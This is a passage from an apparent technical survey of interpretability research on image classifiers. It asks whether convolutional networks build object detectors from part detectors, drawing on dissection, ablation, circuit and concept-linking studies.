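In *Scalable Visual Attribute Extraction through Hidden Layers of a Residual ConvNet* (2021), Baloian, Murrugarra-Llerena and Saavedra tested how well the layers of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 distinguish colours and textures. They collected 100 pictures of clothing for each of ten colours and another 100 for each of ten textures, such as striped, leopard and paisley. For each picture, they averaged each unit's activation map to get a list with one number per unit. They classified each picture by the labels of the five pictures with the most similar lists.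 Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Block 1 is the first convolutional layer.

| Block | Units | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 90.0% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 256 | 93.7% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 512 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| 4 | 1,024 | 88.6% | 93.9% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 78.4% | 92.5% |

Colour was easiest to classify in block 2 and texture in block 4, the same order as in dissection's profile. In the last block, the method still recognized the colour of nearly four garments in five, and texture was almost as easy to classify as at its peak. The result for texture was low in block 1. A pattern such as paisley is too large for a single first-layer filter, so the texture labels that dissection gives to first-layer units probably describe finer structure.

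Colour accuracy falls from 93.7% to 78.4%, which more than triples the number of errors, but the last block has not necessarily lost that much information, because the method gives all 2,048 units equal weight when it compares two pictures. If most units respond to the type of garment, a red dress may come out closer to a blue dress than to a red sock, even if a few units still separate red from blue. A classifier that learned which units to use might do better. Equal weighting could also help to explain why nearest neighbours in the late layers of other classifiers share fewer low-level properties.

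Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, measured colour in individual units without making it compete with other labels. They studied VGG-M, an ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they took up to 100 image patches that activated it most and averaged them, giving more weight to stronger activations. If the patches share a colour, the average keeps it; if their colours differ, the average turns greyish. The researchers then found the direction $\mathbf{v}$ in which the colours of the average image vary most, and compared it with the direction $\mathbf{b}$ that runs from black to white:

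$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

The colour index is 0 for a unit whose average image varies only in brightness and 1 for one whose average image varies only in colour. Rafegas and colleagues found colour-selective units at every level of the network, though they were most common in the early layers. One unit in conv4 responded to red mushrooms. An early unit could also be selective for an object, as was one in conv2 that responded strongly to digital clocks despite a receptive field of only 27 pixels. Giving each unit a single label would hide the mushroom unit's colour or the simple pattern that presumably identifies the clocks.

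Colour also affects how networks classify pictures. When Rafegas and colleagues converted ImageNet pictures to greyscale, the share that VGG-M misclassified rose from 27.5% to 51.1%. A ResNet-50 tested by Burgert and colleagues kept 92% of its accuracy without colour. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Burgert and colleagues used 16 broad categories and mostly pictures that a ResNet-50 had already classified with high confidence, while VGG-M had to choose among 1,000 classes, some of which differ mainly in colour. Greyscale pictures are also unfamiliar to a network trained on colour photographs, so part of the loss may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information.

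If colour remains in the last layers while so few units there have a colour label, it must be spread over many units. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this on an ImageNet-trained AlexNet with Broden. For every concept, they learned a set of weights $w_k$, one for each unit in a layer, and used the weighted units together to predict which pixels belong to the concept:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbf{1}\left(A_k(x) > T_k\right)\right)$$

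Here $A_k(x)$ and $T_k$ are the activation map and the threshold from dissection. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a value between 0 and 1, and pixels with values above 0.5 count as part of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi compared these predictions with those of the best single unit on new images.

Combinations of units did better than single units on average, starting in conv1, and up to four times as well for some colours. Performance improved with depth for most types of concept, but not for colour. When Fong and Vedaldi varied how many of conv5's 256 units they combined, performance peaked at 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Colour in conv5 is therefore spread over roughly half the layer, so dissection would find little of it.

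The figure of 16 units for objects supports part of Freiesleben's objection. The best single "dog" unit in conv5 captures only some of the layer's information about where dogs are, and other units add to it. Information about objects is still concentrated in far fewer units than information about colours, so a profile based on single units overstates how much the content of the layers changes. The profile reflects a real change in what single units are most specific to, along with a change in how the network distributes information about colour.

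Net2Vec is also limited because its weights are trained on Broden's labels, so good performance proves only that the layer contains the information. The three fully connected layers after conv5 may combine conv5's units differently, or may not use the colour information that a combination of 128 units can recover.

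## What the progression shows about feature composition

Introductions to neural networks often explain the order of concept types as a process of assembly. On this account, the network finds edges, joins them into textures and parts, and puts the parts together into objects. The explanation combines three separate claims:

- **Order:** with depth, units match more complex concepts.
- **Dependence:** later units compute their values from the values of earlier units.
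- **Feature composition:** a unit for an object computes its value from units for the object's parts.

Dissection measures only the order in which concepts appear across layers. Later units depend on earlier ones in every layered network, trained or not, since a conv4 unit's only input is the activation maps of conv3. Feature composition is a stronger claim, because it specifies which earlier units matter and what they detect. It could be false in a network where both the order and the dependence hold.

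### Two networks with the same layer profile

A small example proves this. Two networks, A and B, are identical except for their last layer. The layer before it has four units, which detect wheels, windows, the colour red and a shiny texture. Each has the value 1 if its pattern is in the picture and 0 if not. The last layer has a single unit with the value

$$\text{car} = \max(0,\; w_1\,\text{wheel} + w_2\,\text{window} + w_3\,\text{red} + w_4\,\text{shiny} - 1)$$

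In network A, the four weights are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the unit uses only wheels and windows. In network B they are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so it uses only colour and texture. The table shows the values for five test pictures.

| Picture | wheel | window | red | shiny | Car unit in A | Car unit in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shiny red car | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| matt black bicycle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
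| white house | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| brick wall | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| black piano | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, the last unit is active only on the car. If each picture counts as one pixel, that unit's IoU with "car" is 1. Both networks therefore have the same layer profile, with two part units, one colour unit and one texture unit followed by one object unit, even though only network A detects the car by combining parts.

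With real photographs, the two car units could agree less closely than this and still both count as car detectors. The unit in B could miss every matt car, as long as "car" remained its best match and its IoU stayed above 0.04.

Two kinds of test can distinguish the networks. The first uses pictures in which the parts and the paint don't occur together. The car unit has the value 1 in A and 0 in B for a matt grey car, and 0 in A and 1 in B for a polished red apple. The second test changes the network. Setting the wheel unit to zero while the network processes the red car reduces the car unit to 0 in A but leaves it at 1 in B.

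Some real object units may resemble the one in network B. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places365. Of the 256 units in conv5, 117 changed labels. The old and new concepts had similar shapes in 47 cases, similar textures in 31 and similar colours in 18. One unit that had detected white dogs ended up detecting waterfalls, after matching "white" and "crystalline" in between. This suggests that its dog label depended partly on colour, although the additional training could also have changed the earlier layers and therefore the unit's inputs.

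### Whether parts come before objects

In AlexNet, part units do not appear in earlier layers than object units, although they should if the network assembled objects from parts. Both types are most numerous in conv4. Conv1 and conv2 have no part units, so none of the 133 object units in the first three layers (36% of the network's 374) can take its input from a part unit.

This rules out only the simplest version of feature composition. Several units could together represent a part even if none has a part label, and people could not describe about a third of AlexNet's units. Many of the early object units probably detect surfaces such as grass, which have no parts to assemble.

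VGG-16 fits the textbook sequence a little better, since the number of different parts its units match peaks two layers before the number of object classes does. But in the layer where parts peak, units already match 28 object classes and 25 parts, and the part labels include halves of whole objects.

Even if part detectors clearly peaked in an earlier layer than object detectors, that would not prove that the network builds object detectors from part detectors, since the later units might not use the part units' outputs, as in network B.

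### How well units detect parts

Dissection's part counts depend on a vocabulary in which objects outnumber parts. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, avoided this imbalance by looking only for parts. They tested 105 parts from 16 object classes, using PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined object parts. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first to classify ImageNet images and then to detect 20 kinds of object.

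They treated each unit as a part detector. Each local peak in the unit's activation map counted as a detection, scored by the peak's height. Since receptive fields are square and often much larger than a part, they trained a linear formula for each unit and part to convert the peak into a box of the right size and position. A detection was correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with the true box. They measured overall performance by average precision, which is 100% if a detector finds every instance of the part and ranks all of them above its false alarms.

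One unit may detect only some versions of a part, so Gonzalez-Garcia's team also searched each layer for the combination of units that detected the part best. The table gives averages over all 105 parts.

| Layer | Best single unit | Best combination | Units in the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 9.0% | 9.6% | 6.9 |
| conv2 | 12.4% | 14.4% | 19.1 |
| conv3 | 16.5% | 19.1% | 24.0 |
| conv4 | 17.8% | 21.1% | 24.6 |
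| conv5 | 19.0% | 24.2% | 18.8 |

Except for a few small parts, part detection improves up to the last convolutional layer rather than peaking in the middle of the network. The best single unit for a cat's eye scored about 10% in conv2 and conv3 but only about 4% in conv4 and conv5, while the best unit for a cat's head improved from 21% in conv2 to 54% in conv5. We would expect eye detection to peak before head detection if the network built heads from eyes, but even the best eye detectors were poor.

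Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues made the test easier for the network by showing it only the area around each object and using photographs from its training set. The conversion into boxes also raised the average for the best single units in conv5 from 6.1% to 19.0%. In conv1, where a unit covers 11 pixels, the best unit for the body of a bottle reached 73%. It can hardly have recognized the bottle, so more likely the conversion formula had learned where the body usually is in a picture cropped to a bottle. The improvement from layer to layer is therefore more informative than the scores themselves.

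Despite this help, only 34 of the 105 parts had a combination of conv5 units with an average precision above 30%, the threshold Gonzalez-Garcia's team used for counting a part as emerged. For 71 parts, a combination found more than half of the instances, but often with many false alarms. The combinations were best at detecting large parts, such as torsos, and smaller parts that help identify the object, such as wheels.

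The results depended on the training task. The next table gives the average precision of the best combinations for several networks. For VGG-16, the columns refer to the last layer in each of the last three convolutional groups.

| Network | Training | Third layer or group | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet, then object detection | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
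| AlexNet | object detection only | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| AlexNet | Places | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, then object detection | 12.9% | 21.5% | 26.1% |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 12.4% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

The scene classifier hardly improved after conv3, which fits the low number of part units that dissection found in the Places version of AlexNet. Gonzalez-Garcia's team concludes that a network learns parts to the degree its task requires. The weak result for object detection alone probably comes from its small training set.

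### Whether object classes depend on part units

The same study also tested which units matter for recognizing an object. For every conv5 unit and object class, two annotators looked at the ten pictures of that class that activated the unit most. They checked whether the active regions showed the same thing in at least seven of them. On average, 7% of the units responded to a part of the object, 3% to the background and 10% to something else, such as a colour, a texture or a piece of a part. Most of the others responded to nothing the annotators could identify. A unit could also respond to different things in different classes. One unit responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats.

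Gonzalez-Garcia and his co-authors then set each unit to zero and recorded how much the score for the correct class fell. For a typical class, only nine of the 256 units had a clear effect. The average class score, initially 69.2, fell by 48.6 points when all nine were set to zero, but by only 28.8 when the roughly 247 others were. Of the influential units, 40% responded to an object part, compared with 7% of all units.

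This is direct evidence that the network uses part units to recognize objects. But the object in this test is one of the network's final outputs, so the test doesn't show whether a hidden unit labelled "car" uses a hidden unit labelled "wheel". The test also doesn't support the idea that the network recognizes objects from whole parts alone, because about 30% of the influential units responded to other concepts, mostly pieces or combinations of parts, and 18% responded to nothing identifiable.

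In another test, the researchers blacked out one part at a time in the photographs. Covering the wheels greatly impaired recognition of bicycles, and covering the head did the same for cats. Parts whose removal impaired recognition more were also easier to detect in conv5 (correlation 0.65). This evidence is weaker, because blacking out a part also removes its colours and textures, which could stop either network in the toy example from recognizing the car. Removing a large part also deletes more of the picture, and the drop in recognition correlated even more strongly with part size (0.87).

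### Weights between units

Reading a unit's weights is the most direct way to find out what it uses. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*, where they studied circuits, which are small groups of units together with the weights that connect them. Activity in an earlier unit raises the later unit's activity if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Because the weights form a grid, they also show where the earlier pattern has to be.

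Their example closest to the textbook account is a car unit in mixed4c, a middle layer. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part. The unit is wired like network A, except that its weights also depend on the position of the parts.

The second example, a circuit for dog heads, extends over four layers. One group of units detects heads facing left and a mirrored group detects heads facing right, and the two groups inhibit each other. A later unit combines them and responds to a head in either direction. Units for a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. The arrangement of parts matters in this circuit, although the network could have learned to detect eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, as the success of classifiers based on small patches might suggest.

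The dog-head circuit also shows that composition can mix concept types, since detecting the head depends on both a texture (fur) and parts (eyes and a snout). A real object unit can therefore fall between the units in networks A and B.

The evidence is most complete for curves. Curve units in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and their main inputs are simpler curve units and line units in earlier layers. In the 5×5 grid of weights between an early curve unit and a later one with the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve. The later unit thus responds to short pieces of curve arranged along the path of a longer one. The weights from early units with the opposite orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of such a circuit by hand, following their explanation, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is strong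 evidence that the explanation is right, although the evidence concerns simple shapes rather than objects and their parts.

Olah's team picked these circuits by hand and calls its general claims speculative. Each circuit also has many smaller weights whose role the team does not fully understand. A unit with a few large weights from wheel and window units could get much of its input from hundreds of small weights, and the published examples do not show how much comes from each. The 5×5 grids are also simplified, because InceptionV1 computes this connection in two steps, and multiplying the weights of both steps together leaves out the zeroing of negative values between them.

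Units with several meanings make circuits harder to interpret. In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads its information about cars over several units that mostly seem to detect dogs. A unit in a later layer could use them to recognize cars, but their labels would suggest that it relies on dog features. If two connected units each have five meanings, the weight between them could represent a connection between any of 25 pairs of meanings.

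It is also unclear how typical these circuits are. The car and dog-head circuits show that a classifier can build object detectors from part detectors, but not how many object units work this way. Curve units occur in many networks, but Olah and colleagues describe their evidence that circuits recur across networks as anecdotal.

### Links between concepts in successive layers

Automated methods can examine more connections than a person can read. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, map the concepts that a network uses for one class and the connections between them. Their concepts are directions in a layer's activations, meaning particular mixtures of units, so a concept can involve many units. The method has three steps:

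1. Run pictures of the class through the network and divide each picture into regions with similar activations, layer by layer.
2. Group similar regions from different pictures. Each group is a concept of that layer.
3. For a concept in an earlier layer and one in a later layer, calculate whether a small shift of the earlier activations towards the first concept moves the later activations closer to the second.

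One example is how a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet recognized the class "tow truck". In the first layers, stripe-like patterns and the colour brown contributed to a concept of green and brown stripes. In the middle of the network, wheels and patches of asphalt in layer 8 contributed to "wheel on the road" in layer 9. In layer 13, the class depended on the truck itself and on a background concept that covered roads, trees, people and the car being towed.

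The wheel example is a case of composition, but it combines a wheel with asphalt, so the result is a part in its surroundings rather than a whole object. The textbook sequence includes neither this kind of combination nor materials such as asphalt.

Measuring sensitivity in this way is better evidence than comparing labels. For the red car in the toy example, slightly increasing the wheel unit's activation raises the car unit's activation in A but has no effect in B. The result is less clear with real concepts. The method finds the direction for "wheel" by separating pictures of wheels from random pictures, so that direction may also include dark colours or round outlines.

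Kowal and colleagues divide the pictures starting from the last layer and working back, and they search for earlier concepts only inside the regions of later ones. The nesting of smaller concepts inside larger ones is therefore partly a product of their method. They calculate the strengths of the connections separately, so the nesting alone does not determine them.

In *ConceptFlow*, Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025) link named concepts instead. They trained two small networks, one with three convolutional layers to tell even from odd handwritten digits, and one with five to tell meat-eating from plant-eating animals. They labelled the pictures with concepts and arranged the concepts in levels beforehand, which for digits were strokes, local shapes and whole digits.

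One method creates an image of the pattern each filter has learned, lays it over a photograph and runs the result through the network. An added module then scores how relevant each concept is. If a concept's scores at one filter rise and fall across the pictures together with another concept's scores at a filter in the next layer, the method links the two. In the digit network, it linked vertical strokes and curves to cornered shapes, and those shapes to the digit 7. In the animal network, it linked "black" and "furry" to tails and claws, and these to "seal" through traits such as speed.

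These links are correlations, which cannot distinguish the two toy networks. Across the five test pictures, the car unit has a correlation of 0.61 with each of the wheel, window, red and shiny units in both A and B. Mu and colleagues also get the scores for both layers by running altered versions of the same photographs through the whole network, so two scores could be correlated even if the two filters were not strongly connected.

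Their pruning experiment is more informative because it changes the network. They set the weights between linked filters to zero and measured accuracy. In the digit network, removing about 30% of all connections this way reduced accuracy to around 50%, which is no better than guessing. When they instead removed nearly 95% of the connections between unlinked filters, accuracy was still around 60%. In the animal network, removing connections between linked filters did not cause the steepest fall, but it eventually lowered accuracy to 40%, which is worse than guessing.

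The linked connections clearly matter for the digit task, but this does not prove that they matter because they carry the named concepts. To test that, one could cut the connections from cornered shapes to the digit 7 and check whether accuracy falls more for sevens than for other digits. The most common links ran from complex concepts to simple ones as well as from simple to complex. Signals in these networks travel only forwards, so a link from a complex concept to a simple one means that the complex one had high scores in the earlier layer. A strict progression from strokes to digits would not produce many such links.

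More recent work still treats the order in which concepts appear across layers as evidence of a hierarchy. In *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained three additional layers on the output of a CLIP model, each with its own training signal. By inspecting examples, they found units for specific things such as eggnog in the first layer, groups with a shared function such as chains, knots and padlocks in the second, and backgrounds such as water in the third. These examples support the claim that the kind of concept changes across layers, but showing a link between padlock units and the unit for fastening things would require testing the weights or removing units.

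### Removing units from a scene classifier

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues tested whether the network uses the objects it detects to recognize scenes. They set units in conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, to zero without retraining the network. They measured how well it could still distinguish one scene class from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

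For "ski resort", the four most important units were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. The table shows the effect of removing different sets of the layer's 512 units.

| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

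The last column measures a harder task, choosing the correct class out of 365, where guessing gives 0.27%.

The network therefore relies mostly on twenty units to recognize ski resorts, and those units matter little for the other classes. The pattern was the same across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The units that were important to many classes also matched their concepts best.

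Bau and colleagues found a related effect when they altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change was too small for a person to notice, but it weakened the responses of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It also strengthened the responses of units for beds, heads and sofas, even though the picture contained none of these.

Together, these results are good evidence for one level of composition, in which the network recognizes a scene from units that match objects in it. They do not show that each unit contributes because of the object in its label. The snow unit may respond to any smooth white area, and removing it would then impair scene recognition just as much as if it detected only snow.

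The experiments also don't show how the network builds its object units. Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer and measured the effect on scene classes, so they didn't test the connections from parts to objects. One could test these connections by removing the conv5_1 units that match parts of a house, measuring the response of the house unit in conv5_3, and comparing the result with the effect of removing equally active units for colours and materials. If the house unit depends on the part units, removing them should weaken it more than removing the colour and material units does, and should affect the tree unit much less.

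They ran a similar removal test on an image generator trained on pictures of churches. Switching off 20 tree units in its fourth layer reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% and left the buildings intact. The generator filled in walls and windows where trees had stood in front of them. Those units clearly help to produce trees, but the test treats each tree as a whole, so it does not show whether the generator assembles a tree from a trunk and leaves.

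### Networks with residual connections

The textbook account assumes that each layer replaces the previous layer's features with more complex ones. Residual networks such as ResNet don't have to work this way. They consist of blocks, and most blocks add their result to their input:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the set of activations entering block $l$, and $F_l$ is what the block computes. If $F_l$ adds nothing to a unit, that unit's value passes through unchanged. A late unit can therefore receive a colour signal from an early block without any part or object unit in between, which makes wiring like network B's easy to learn.

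Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber proposed in 2017 that successive blocks often refine an estimate of the same features instead of building new ones. On this view, an early block might compute a rough signal for a wheel, and the following blocks would make it more accurate. Layer profiles alone can hardly distinguish refining a feature from building a new one, because a unit that matches "wheel" in one block but passes the cut-off only after several corrections would look like a new detector in the later block.

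Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, examined when features become available in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They extracted 10,000 features from the layer just before the class outputs, about five times as many as the layer has units. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activations. For every earlier layer, they then tested how well a linear formula could predict the feature from that layer's activations. The complexity of a feature $z$ is

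$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n} I_l(z)$$

where $n$ is the number of layers tested and $I_l(z)$ measures how much the activations of layer $l$ improve the prediction. Suppose there are ten layers. A feature with $I_l = 0.8$ in all of them has a complexity of 0.2. If the value is 0.8 only in the last two layers and 0 before, the complexity is 0.84.

The simplest features resembled colour detectors, including some for grass and sky, or responded to lines and blurred backgrounds. The more complex ones detected ears, curves and structured objects. Broden classes grass as an object and an ear as a part, yet detecting grass takes less computation, so complexity does not follow Broden's concept types. This gives another reason why part units do not appear before object units in AlexNet, and it supports the suspicion that many early object units detect surfaces.

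Fel and colleagues found that simple features tend to pass through the residual connections from early layers to the last one, while the blocks build complex features step by step. Their examples fit both refinement and construction. One feature looked much the same at block 10 as in the layer before the class outputs, while another became predictable only at the end of the network.

An early layer could contain a feature in a form that the measure's linear formula cannot extract. The feature would then seem more complex than it is, and might appear to be newly built in a late block. The results also come from a single ResNet50, and they show when information becomes available but not which earlier features a block combines.

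Complex features also tended to matter less for the network's decisions than simple ones. They appeared later in training, while the features that mattered most gradually became available in earlier layers. The depth at which a trained network detects a feature therefore depends partly on how useful that feature was during training.
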